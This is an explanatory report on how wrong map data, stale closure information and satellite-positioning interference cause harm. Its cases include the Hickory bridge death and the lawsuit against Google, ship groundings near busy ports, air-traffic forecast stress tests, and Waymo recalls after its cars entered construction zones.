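Accounts of the barriers conflict. The State Highway Patrol said that barricades normally blocked the bridge but had been removed after vandalism and were missing that night, according to Mahoning Matters' *Dad of 2 died after driving off collapsed bridge, family says* (2023). The family's complaint accuses the owners of failing for years to keep the bridge barricaded. In both accounts, nothing stopped Paxson's car. Neighbours put concrete barriers on the road after his death.

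The map was one of several protections that failed. Either a barrier or a correct map would probably have prevented the crash on its own. With a correct map, the planner would have used the other way out of the neighbourhood. Street lights might also have helped.

It is less clear how much an attentive driver could have done. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 23 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to react, and on a wet road it could need another 31 metres to stop. The total of 54 metres is about the distance at which dipped headlights often show an unlit object, and a hole in the road reflects less light than an object does. At 25 miles per hour, the total falls to about 33 metres. Paxson's speed is not in the published accounts, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that the margin was small at an ordinary speed.

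The washout also caused trouble for people who knew about it. Catawba County told WSOC-TV that the washout delayed emergency vehicles and cost the school district an extra $14,000 a year in fuel. An ambulance crew with an outdated map could lose more time by driving to the creek before discovering that it had to go around.

### How a correction reaches the live map

Google Maps users can report errors through a form called "Suggest an edit". The Hickory case has an unusually full record of what can happen after a report, because the family's lawyers collected Google's emails.

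| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | The bridge washes out |
| September 2020 | A resident reports the missing bridge, and Google replies that the report is in review |
| November 2020 | The same resident reports it again and receives a similar reply |
| 30 September 2022 | Paxson dies |
| October 2022 | The family's lawyers submit an edit, and Google replies that the update has been published |
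| April 2023 | Google Maps still directs drivers over the bridge, according to the family |
| 19 September 2023 | The family sues |
| The following Thursday | Google Maps stops directing drivers over the bridge |

The last date comes from an SFGate story that Hiru News reposted. SFGate asked Google why the route had stayed up for so long and got no answer.

A correction has to pass through several steps before it protects anyone. The user's report first has to identify the right piece of road. A person or program then has to decide whether to believe it, perhaps by checking it against aerial photographs, official records, other reports or the movements of phones. If the company accepts the report, it has to change the map and the graph that the route planner searches. It also has to make sure that the next import of data from elsewhere doesn't overwrite the change.

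The two 2020 reports appear to have stalled while awaiting a decision from Google. The resident had stated clearly that the bridge had washed away years earlier and that nobody planned to repair it. More than two years after the first report, Google was still directing drivers across the missing bridge. Google hasn't explained whether a person ever read either report, and the family alleges that nobody acted on them.

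The October 2022 edit seems to have failed later in the process. Google said it had published the update, but the planner was still using the bridge six months afterwards. The edit may have changed the displayed map without removing the link from the graph, or a later import may have restored the bridge, much as the A9 near Perth kept reverting to closed after each correction. Google Maps dropped the route within days of the lawsuit becoming news, so the delay was probably not technical.

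The family's lawyers also pointed out that a rival service, MapQuest, showed the road correctly. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots and found a break at the creek in MapQuest's map but not in Google's. This suggests that a mapping company could obtain the information, but it is weaker evidence of what Google could have known in 2022, because the station published the comparison a year after the crash.

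### When should one report be enough?

A company has good reasons to check reports before acting on them. Users make mistakes, and some would falsely report a closure to keep traffic away from their own houses. But the right amount of proof depends on how much harm it does to mark an open road as closed, and how much it does to leave a closed road on the map.

Suppose a route over a bridge that may have collapsed takes 10 minutes and the other route takes 14. If the bridge is gone, a driver who notices in time drives five minutes to the gap, five minutes back and then 14 minutes by the other route, 24 minutes in total. If the probability that the bridge is gone is p, the average trip takes 10 + 14p minutes, which is less than 14 as long as p is below about 29 percent. A planner that minimizes only average travel time would therefore keep recommending the bridge even if there were a one-in-four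 chance that it had collapsed.

Suppose that one in 10,000 drivers who reach the gap fails to see it and dies, and that the planner counts a death as 40 lost years, or about 21 million minutes. This adds about 2,100p minutes to the average and lowers the threshold from 29 percent to about 0.2 percent. One specific report from a resident would surely raise the probability above that. If the report were false, each driver would lose four minutes.

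The same rule would work poorly for a motorway. Closing a main road on one person's report could send thousands of cars through a village, as the false closures in Scotland did, and the authorities would almost always notice a missing motorway bridge. A service could act immediately on a report of danger when the road is quiet and the detour is short, and ask for more evidence when the road is busy or the detour is long. It could also route drivers around the road or show a warning while it reviews the report.

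Volunteers edit OpenStreetMap, a free map, and their changes enter its database at once, without waiting for approval. A bad edit can therefore go live as quickly as a good one, though other volunteers can reverse it. Navigation apps that use the map copy it at intervals, so a driver may still have an old version for days or longer.

### Negligence, and the defences to it

Paxson's widow, Alicia, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for negligence, along with two companies and an individual who the family says owned or controlled the bridge and the surrounding land. Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement by the family's law firm, attributes his death to "dangerously outdated" maps. The family argues that a company offering directions must keep its maps accurate, review reports of danger promptly and avoid routing people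 over bridges it has been told are gone. It also argues that Google should have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013, although a quiet road produces little such data.

A jury would have to decide whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care and breached it by failing to redirect or warn him, according to McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a discussion of the case for law students. The family would also have to prove that the breach caused his death, which requires evidence that he was following Google's directions when he reached the bridge. The other defendants could be liable as owners even if Google avoided liability.

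In an earlier case, a car hit Lauren Rosenberg while she was walking along a highway without sidewalks, and she blamed Google's directions for taking her there. According to Enjuris, a legal information site, the court found that Google owed her no duty that could support a negligence claim. *Google Maps Shows the Path to Avoiding Liability for User Injuries* (2011), a post on the law firm blog Augmented Legality, predicted that the ruling would help shield digital publishers when users hurt themselves.

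Rosenberg could see the traffic and the missing sidewalk, whereas the gap in the bridge was hard to see at night. The Paxson family also has emails showing that Google received a warning about this bridge. A court could still worry that a duty to investigate every user's report would be too heavy for a service as large as Google Maps. The Rosenberg ruling came from a court in Utah, so it doesn't bind one in North Carolina.

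Paxson's own driving matters more in North Carolina than it would in most US states. Under the state's contributory negligence rule, an injured person who was even slightly careless generally recovers nothing. This defence normally fails if the defendant was grossly negligent or acted wilfully or wantonly. The family alleges all of these, and the 2020 emails are central to their case because ignoring a known danger is worse than not knowing about it. The allegation also supports their claim for punitive damages.

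Google might also rely on its terms of use. In *Google sued over collapsed bridge death*, a discussion on OpenStreetMap's forum, a contributor noted that nearly every navigation company disclaims any warranty for its directions, but was unsure whether this would defeat a negligence claim.

Google expressed sympathy, said that it aims to provide accurate routes and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. McClatchy, the newspaper group behind the Mahoning Matters story, could not reach the other defendants. *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow* (Gilbert, 2023) identifies James Tarlton, the individual named in the suit, as a Hickory real estate businessman affiliated with one of the two companies. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported since, so the family's claims about Google and the owners remain allegations.

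### Bareilly, the Mojave Desert and Etawah

Three men died in northern India in November 2024 when their car fell from a bridge over the Ramganga river near Bareilly, in Uttar Pradesh. Floods had carried away part of the bridge. BBC News reported that local people knew to avoid it but the men came from elsewhere, and that there were no barriers or warning signs. Police suspected that the men had been following Google Maps.

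The police complaint listed four engineers from the state's road department and an unnamed Google Maps official. Google said it was cooperating with the investigation. The suspects reflect the two failures, an open approach to a broken bridge and a map that apparently still showed it as usable. The complaint doesn't establish fault, and no outcome appears to have been widely reported. Unlike the Hickory bridge, this bridge had a public owner, which could have blocked the road and told mapping companies about the damage.

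On 19 November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut through the Mojave Desert on a dirt track unsuitable for ordinary cars (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). Pujol's headline puts the damage at $5,000. SFGate reported at the time that a dust storm had disrupted the main motorway to California, which made the detour look faster. Google apologized and stopped recommending those roads for the trip. Pujol adds that a sheriff in Arizona issued a new warning about the app in the summer of 2026.

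The storm explains why drivers wanted another route, but the planner was wrong to treat the track as an acceptable one. To prevent this, a map must record whether a road is paved and whether an ordinary car can use it, and the planner must take that into account. The drivers could see that the road was unpaved, so they had a choice that Paxson probably did not have. However, turning round may have been difficult once a line of cars had followed the same advice onto a narrow track.

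The evidence that bad map data caused a crash is thinnest for one near Etawah, also in Uttar Pradesh, in July 2026. A family from Bhopal was driving to a wedding when their car left the road and ended up in a canal, injuring five people, according to the OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal*. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of harm involving AI, and software wrote this summary from press coverage. The summary attributes the crash to the app directing the family onto a dangerous route, but it also mentions heavy rain and darkness, in which a car can slide off a correctly mapped road. It does not establish whether the road was closed, missing or just narrow.

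### Why drivers keep following the directions

Drivers sometimes follow directions that conflict with what they can see. In a survey of 872 owners of in-car navigation systems (Forbes and Burnett, 2007), about four in five said they had received inaccurate guidance, and nearly a quarter admitted obeying an inaccurate or potentially dangerous instruction at least once. The survey relied on drivers' recollections from a time when the devices were less accurate, and most of the errors they obeyed presumably caused no harm.

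Serious cases are too rare to study in a survey, so Allen Yilun Lin, Brent Hecht and colleagues (2017) collected news reports for *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. They found detailed reports of 158 incidents involving navigation technology and coded what went wrong in each. Missing data about the road's characteristics, such as its surface, contributed to more than 24 percent of the incidents. The Mojave detour would fit that group. News reports favour dramatic events and often repeat the explanation of the driver, who has a reason to blame the device. The study therefore can't show how often directions lead to accidents, but it suggests which errors are worth fixing.

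Experiments in other settings show how strongly people can defer to a machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, participants with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Participants also followed some of the aid's wrong recommendations, even though instruments they knew to be reliable showed otherwise.

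A driver who assumes a bridge is intact because the screen shows no warning makes an error of omission, while one who follows an instruction to turn onto a dirt track despite its appearance makes an error of commission. If Paxson was following the app, his death looks more like the result of an error of omission, because he may have seen little to contradict the map until it was too late.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent emergency. A robot led each of 26 participants to a room, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants, including those who had just seen the robot make mistakes, followed it instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. In small follow-up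 tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. The experiment was very different from driving on a rainy road, and participants may have trusted the university not to put them in danger. A driver following a famous company's app may make a similar assumption.

Following the app can be reasonable given what the driver knows. Suppose it has sent the driver somewhere impassable once for every 1,000 trips on which it was right. The driver then notices that the street is empty and unlit, which is ten times as likely on a wrong route as on a right one. The chance that the route is wrong rises only from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Most drivers would carry on, and about 99 times out of 100 they would get home. The more reliable the app usually is, the stronger the evidence a driver needs before doubting it,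 so a rare error in an accurate map can be more dangerous to the driver who encounters it than the frequent errors in a poor map.

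## What happens when a vehicle's own position is wrong?

A route planner with a correct map and a good forecast still gives wrong directions if it has the wrong position for the vehicle. On a road, the usual result is a missed turn or a needless change of route. Ships and aircraft have no road to check their position against, and position errors have caused ships to run aground. A receiver that loses its position usually shows this, but one that accepts a false signal displays the wrong position as if it were correct.

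### How satellite positioning works and fails

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. The receiver's clock is imprecise, and a clock error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to every distance. The measured distance to satellite i is therefore

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + b + εᵢ

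where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, b the clock error expressed in metres and εᵢ any remaining error. The receiver has to find three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites.

Buildings add to the remaining error. A tall building can block the direct signal while a wall across the street reflects it to the receiver. If the reflected path is 40 metres longer, the receiver overestimates its distance to that satellite by 40 metres, and the calculated position shifts. The first section described how such shifts assign a car's speed to the wrong road. They can also make the planner start its search from the service road and tell a driver who is already on the motorway to join it.

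Other transmitters can interfere with a receiver by jamming, which drowns out the genuine signals, or by spoofing, which misleads the receiver with fake ones (Fortune, 2020). A jammed receiver gives no position or an erratic one, so the driver or crew has a chance to notice. A spoofed receiver can show a steady, plausible position that is wrong, and sometimes the wrong time. News reports often use "jamming" for both.

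### Checking the satellites against one another

Receivers in the open often pick up eight or more satellites, and the extra ones make it possible to check the answer. Aviation engineers call the basic method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The receiver finds the position and clock error that best fit all the distances, then measures how far each distance is from that fit. If rᵢ is the mismatch for satellite i and σ is the normal size of a distance error, the test adds up the squares:

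T = (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / σ²

When there are only ordinary random errors, T averages n − 4, because the receiver estimates four unknowns from the n measurements. With eight satellites, T averages 4 and exceeds 18.5 about once in 1,000 checks, so 18.5 is a reasonable alarm level. Suppose σ is 5 metres and one measured distance is 40 metres too long. For a satellite in a typical part of the sky, T then averages about 36, and the alarm usually goes off. An error of 15 metres raises the average only to about 8.5 and usually doesn't trigger the alarm.

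The test needs at least five satellites to detect an error and at least six to identify the faulty satellite. Any four distances fit some position perfectly, so four satellites provide no check. With five, leaving out any one leaves four that fit perfectly, so the receiver can't tell which is at fault. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and look for a remaining five that agree.

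But agreement does not guarantee that the position is right. If every signal is false and they all fit the same wrong position, the mismatches are small and T stays low. The check is good at catching one faulty satellite or a single reflection, but it offers little protection against a complete set of false signals. A vehicle needs evidence from something other than satellites to detect those.

### Why a slow drift is harder to reject than a sudden jump

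Cars have several sources of position information besides satellites. Wheel sensors count turns, inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and the map limits the estimated position to places where a car can drive. The standard way to combine these with satellite data is a Kalman filter. Many times a minute, it predicts the car's position from the previous estimate and the motion sensors, compares the prediction with the new satellite position, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the satellite position.

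That part is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the satellite position's error. If the standard deviations are 3 and 5 metres, K is 9/(9 + 25), or 0.26. The gap between the two positions should have a standard deviation of √34, or 5.8 metres. The filter might reject any satellite position more than three times that distance (17.5 metres) from the prediction, which would rule out a sudden jump of 200 metres.

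If the satellite position drifts away from the true one by half a metre every second, and the filter updates once a second, each new position is only about 2 metres from the prediction because the filter has already shifted its estimate to follow the earlier ones. After ten minutes the estimate is about 300 metres wrong, although no single comparison looked unusual.

Comparing the estimated position with the wheel sensors over a longer distance can catch the drift. If the sensors are accurate to 1 percent, they are off by up to about 100 metres after ten minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, so a 300-metre disagreement with the estimate stands out. The map can also expose the error if the estimate moves into a river or a block of houses. In a grid of parallel streets, however, the software may attach the car to the next street, which can hide the error.

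A drift like this has also happened at sea without a hostile signal. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cruise ship Royal Majesty was about 17 nautical miles off course when it ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995. Its GPS antenna cable had come loose about 34 hours earlier, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone and ignores wind and current. The error grew by an average of only about half a nautical mile an hour. The autopilot kept following the estimate, and the officers did not check it against the ship's separate radio-navigation receiver, which was working.

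### Two accidents near busy ports

The evidence is weaker for the two best-known recent accidents, because no authority appears to have published a final report on either. Most public information about them comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite receiver.

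On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia left its course while sailing from Sudan to Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* (GNSS is the general term for systems such as GPS). Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reported that the ship's broadcast position had made large jumps before the grounding, at one point placing it about 80 kilometres inland.

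Steve Bomgardner, a captain who works for the tracking company Pole Star Global, concluded that GPS jamming caused the MSC Antonia to run aground (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). However, he described fake signals that gave the crew a false position, which is spoofing. Two other tracking companies also identified interference as a probable factor.

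The jumps are good evidence that interference occurred, but they don't confirm its role in the grounding. No crew would steer by a position in the desert, but a smaller error before or between the jumps could have misled the officers. Tracking data can't show which position they were using, or whether they checked the radar and the depth sounder, which both work without satellites.

Five weeks later, at about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided 24 nautical miles off the coast of the United Arab Emirates, near the Strait of Hormuz. Both caught fire, and the coast guard rescued Adalynn's 24 crew members. Iran and Israel had begun exchanging missiles the week before. According to Lloyd's List, UKMTO, a British naval office that passes warnings to merchant ships, had reported more satellite interference in the region the day before the collision.

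The UAE's energy ministry said preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships, the newspaper Aletihad reported. Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* noted that the ministry did not link the collision to the interference. Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, also called it a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict. Frontline has an interest in how the collision is explained, but its account is consistent with the ministry's preliminary finding. At the time, the ministry was still conducting a technical investigation with international bodies, according to Shipping Australia (2025).

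The case for interference is based on the ship's track. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision*, an analysis by a company that sells ship-tracking data, describes sustained disruption during the voyage through the Gulf. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that Front Eagle turned sharply right just before the impact, and that the plotted tracks show both ships turning towards each other.

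Those tracks come from the same broadcasts that earlier showed the ship in Iran, so the turn needs confirmation from radar recordings or the ship's own recorder. If the turn was real, interference could have caused it, because an autopilot holding a planned track will steer to correct a sideways error even when the error exists only in the position data. An officer's mistaken decision could have caused the same turn. Both could also have contributed, since a crew distracted by false positions is more likely to misjudge another ship's movement.

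### Hormuz and other waters in 2026

War returned to the strait on 28 February 2026 and brought interference with it. By August, reports of interference were below their March peak, and UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) described projectiles as a greater concern than electronic disruption. But in its advisory of 12 November, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which gathers security information for shipping, reported that interference persisted in the strait and had increased in the Arabian Gulf (JMIC (2026)).

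By mid-November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation (Harding, 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*). Far fewer ships pass through the strait each day, so the figure must include ships at anchor or sailing elsewhere in the region.

The problem extends beyond war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) opens with radio calls from seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, late on 29 January 2026. In October the British government advised the whole maritime sector to plan for disruption and practise navigating without GPS, Yachting Monthly reported in *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

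### Aircraft

Aviation has better statistics. In June 2025, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, and the airline association IATA published a joint plan on interference. It cited IATA flight data showing that GPS signal losses rose by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. The Swedish Transport Agency counted 55 reported incidents in Swedish airspace in 2023 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025. Part of the Swedish increase may be due to crews becoming more willing to file reports, but IATA's figures come from data recorded on board.

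Losing GPS rarely leaves an airliner's crew lost, because the aircraft carries inertial systems and can use ground beacons, but it does disrupt procedures that depend on GPS. In November 2026, interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland. The aircraft climbed again, switched to another runway direction and landed on time, according to *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026). A Danish naval officer pointed to Russia as the source of that month's interference over Stockholm, while an analyst pointed to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off.

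Short episodes of GPS interference can escape the usual monitoring. About 80 aircraft lost GPS over the southern North Sea within 19 minutes on 9 November, according to HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an independent analysis that traced the source to sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. GPSJAM, a public interference map, showed nothing unusual that day. Its figures cover a whole day, so normal flights before and after the episode probably hid it.

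### How false positions become other people's data

When a driver's position is wrong, the error mostly harms that one trip. Ships and aircraft broadcast their positions (aircraft use a system called ADS-B), so an error in one receiver also enters the traffic data that ports, air traffic controllers and forecasters use.

The resulting picture can be far from the real traffic, as in the Strait of Hormuz. Using AIS broadcasts alone, UKMTO counted 39 full transits in the week to 6 August, about 4 percent of the pre-war level, and warned that its traffic map left out ships sailing with their transmitters off. In late September, tracking data showed transits in single digits while US Navy data showed about 30 a day (JMIC (2026)). In November the Navy counted an average of 34 ships a day that it had assisted, a quarter of the 2025 average for all traffic, while tracking companies saw between a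 few and a little over ten. The two counts cover different groups of ships, so neither is the total.

A forecast built on the broadcasts would therefore predict a nearly empty strait. The gaps are also not random, whereas most of the road experiments silenced sensors at random. JMIC noted that Iranian attacks and pressure fell particularly on ships that kept AIS on, so the ships most at risk have the strongest reason to turn it off.

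Broadcasts can also describe ships or voyages that don't exist. On 23 November, a supposed Iranian tanker with no previous track signalled that it had sailed past the US blockade, but the route was so unlikely that analysts could not accept it at face value (gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026)). A port that used the signal to forecast arrivals could have reserved a berth for a ship that wasn't coming.

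### Testing an air-traffic forecast with damaged data

Few studies test how errors in broadcast positions affect a forecast. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does so for AeroSense, a model that forecasts how many aircraft will enter the airspace around an airport in the next 15 minutes. Most such models use past traffic counts, but AeroSense uses a single snapshot with 18 values for each nearby aircraft, such as position, speed, heading, the altitude the pilot has selected and the distance to the edge of the controlled zone. It converts each aircraft's values into a list of numbers, adjusts each list based on the others, adds the lists together and turns the sum into two forecasts, one for the low-altitude approach zone and one for the busier zone above it.

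The data came from one international airport between March and October 2025 and combined ADS-B with radar, which measures an aircraft's position independently. The researchers trained the model on the first 80 percent of the period and tested it on the last 10 percent, or 22,490 snapshots. On intact data, the average error was 1.308 aircraft in the approach zone and 1.445 in the upper zone. Based on the published percentage errors, average traffic in those zones was about 12 and 34 aircraft.

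They then damaged the test data without retraining the model, as Hamad and colleagues did with road sensors. In one test they removed 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the aircraft at random. In the other they added random noise to 8 of the 18 values, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 times each value's normal spread. Errors grew with the damage in both tests, though more slowly for AeroSense than for two other models that also take lists of aircraft as input. Removing aircraft inside the controlled zones increased errors much more than removing those outside. The paper shows the increases only as curves, so it gives no breakdown point to compare with those for roads.

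Wang and colleagues describe these as controlled stress tests, not simulations of real surveillance failures, and the noise test is milder than it looks. The number of altered values matches the eight for position, motion and cockpit settings, so the values for whether an aircraft is inside a zone, how far it is from the edge and whether it is heading towards the centre apparently stayed correct. Two of those, the heading towards the centre and the inside-or-outside flag, were among the most influential inputs. A real false position would corrupt them too, because software calculates them from the position.

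Random noise also has a mild effect because the model sums the contributions of many aircraft, and independent errors largely cancel in a sum, as they do along a route. If each of 34 aircraft adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the forecast, the total error has a standard deviation of 1.2 aircraft when the errors are independent and 6.8 when they are identical. The larger figure is nearly five times the model's normal average error.

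Interference tends to cause similar errors in several vehicles at once, because nearby receivers that accept the same false signals often calculate similar false positions. In June 2017, for example, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea appeared to be at an airport.

Errors from missing aircraft also don't average out, even when the aircraft are missing at random, because each one can only lower the count. If a tenth of 34 aircraft were missing, a model that simply counted aircraft would miss about three. The researchers filled natural gaps by repeating each aircraft's last known state, which works for a reading or two. But an aircraft flying at 720 kilometres an hour covers 228 kilometres in 19 minutes, the length of the North Sea episode, so repeating its last position for that long would place it far behind its true one. Radar would normally prevent such a long gap at this airport, but a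 forecast based only on broadcasts has no such protection.

Interference far from the airport could also matter. AeroSense normally uses aircraft within 100 kilometres of the controlled zones. Extending this to all the aircraft the authority could track cut the error by 10.9 percent in the approach zone and 32.9 percent in the upper one, but this more accurate version depends on positions from a much larger area.

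The airport already runs AeroSense live to give decision-making staff extra information. On 4 June 2026 it produced a forecast every minute, with average errors of 1.20 and 1.46 aircraft, although it had not been trained on data from that year. In tests as an alarm for busy periods, set at 50 aircraft in the upper zone, it detected 79 percent of those periods, and 71 percent of its alarms were correct. Suppose 55 aircraft are due in that zone and interference makes ten of them appear to be somewhere else. The forecast could fall to about 45, too low to trigger the alarm.

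## What do driverless cars do when map or closure data are missing?

A driverless car has no driver to overrule a bad route, so its sensors must catch whatever the stored map and closure notices leave out. The best-documented failures involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026. Another Waymo car detected flood water on a road in San Antonio, Texas, and slowed down, but still drove into it.

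Most of the evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, when they find a safety defect. Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so these recalls involved new software, new maps or new limits on where the cars could go. The reports give precise dates, but they are Waymo's own accounts, and those on a utility pole, the spring's construction zones and the flood omit the cause of the defect.

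### Stored map and live sensors

Waymo maps an area in detail before its cars carry passengers there. The map records things that rarely change, such as lanes, kerbs and junctions, and covers the road far beyond the range of a car's sensors. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect what the map can't include, such as other vehicles, people, traffic cones and standing water.

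If the company enters a planned ramp closure in its map, the route planner can avoid the ramp before the trip begins. Otherwise, the car has to recognize a sign or a row of cones while driving. At 65 miles per hour it covers 29 metres a second, so a sensor that can identify a closure sign from 150 metres away leaves about five seconds to change lanes or stop.

A closure notice also affects how software should interpret an ambiguous scene. Suppose one freeway ramp in 10,000 is closed on an ordinary night, and a half-hidden sign with a few cones is 50 times as likely at a closed ramp as at an open one. That scene raises the chance that the ramp is closed to only about 0.5 percent. If a notice puts the chance at 90 percent, the same scene raises it to 99.8 percent. Waymo's reports don't explain how its software combines notices with sensor data. But any system that treats the map as evidence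 needs stronger evidence from the road to detect a closure the map lacks.

### A utility pole in a Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. The car had some damage, and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to be met for such a collision to happen.

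| Condition | Waymo's fix |
|---|---|
| The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface | Map update adding the edges |
| The perception system gave the pole a low damage score | Software update improving the response to poles |
| The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while pulling over | None listed |
| No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear | None listed |

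Waymo did not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that a car brakes for a tree but not for a plastic bag. The conditions were probably not independent. Without a mapped edge in front of a pole, the software can choose that strip of ground for pulling over, so the gap in the map made a path through the pole more likely.

Waymo began revising the map on the day of the collision. It updated the software in every affected car by 3 June and the map by 6 June. Adding an edge to the map helps cars avoid only mapped poles, whereas better software also helps them avoid poles installed since the last map update.

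The safety engineer Philip Koopman argued that the map was not at fault, because the whole alley was driveable except for an occasional pole, and that changing the map was only a workaround. Waymo's description differs slightly. It promised to make the map meet its own specifications near poles, which suggests the map had fallen short. Koopman's best guess was that the car had correctly identified the pole, but a wrong setting marked every utility pole as safe to hit. The recall report neither confirms this nor rules it out.

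If Koopman is right, the sensors gave no protection wherever the map lacked an edge. If, for example, the map lacked an edge at one pole in 50 and the sensors misjudged one pole in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, the map and sensors would both fail at one pole in 50,000. But if the software gave every pole a low score, both would fail at one in 50. Koopman also asked how such a score had got through peer review, simulation and road tests. The manoeuvre may be part of the answer, since a car driving down the middle of the alley would probably have missed the pole.

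Assumptions about the road layout can cause software to misinterpret its sensor data. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and didn't predict her path correctly. The person supposed to be monitoring the car had been looking at a phone.

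### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes all 13 events.

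The Phoenix closures were planned, but Waymo did not state whether it had been notified of them or whether its map included them. Its remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better, which suggests that the information was missing, incomplete or unused. The cars also failed to recognize the signs and drove into the closures.

Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area events leaves unclear whether the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. These faults need different fixes. Better perception would help a car that doesn't recognize a closed lane, but not one that recognizes the closure and enters the lane anyway to avoid something else.

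Cones also do little to physically stop a car. The US manual on traffic signs and markings recommends placing them no more than 110 feet apart along a closed lane on a 55-mile-per-hour road, or about seven car lengths. A car can drive between them without touching one, so the closure works only if the driver or software understands what the cones mean.

Some of the cars carried passengers. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one rider feared dying and that cars passed flashing lights. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple whose car sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. Waymo's June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles when a car may be in a construction zone.

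Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had made its first improvements. It restricted freeway driving again after 18 May, began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one.

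Slowing down helps even when the software is unsure. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour but only 17 from 35, which could save a worker who steps into the lane. Waymo also expanded remote assistance, in which its staff help a car from a distance, for cars that have already entered a zone. That help arrives late on a freeway, where a car at 65 miles per hour travels 290 metres if a person takes ten seconds to respond.

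### The November recalls

After the June update, Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

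In the same week, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers carrying out a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, Rivers reported. A traffic break moves along the road and may last only minutes, so a map can't include it, and the car has to recognize it from the patrol cars' behaviour.

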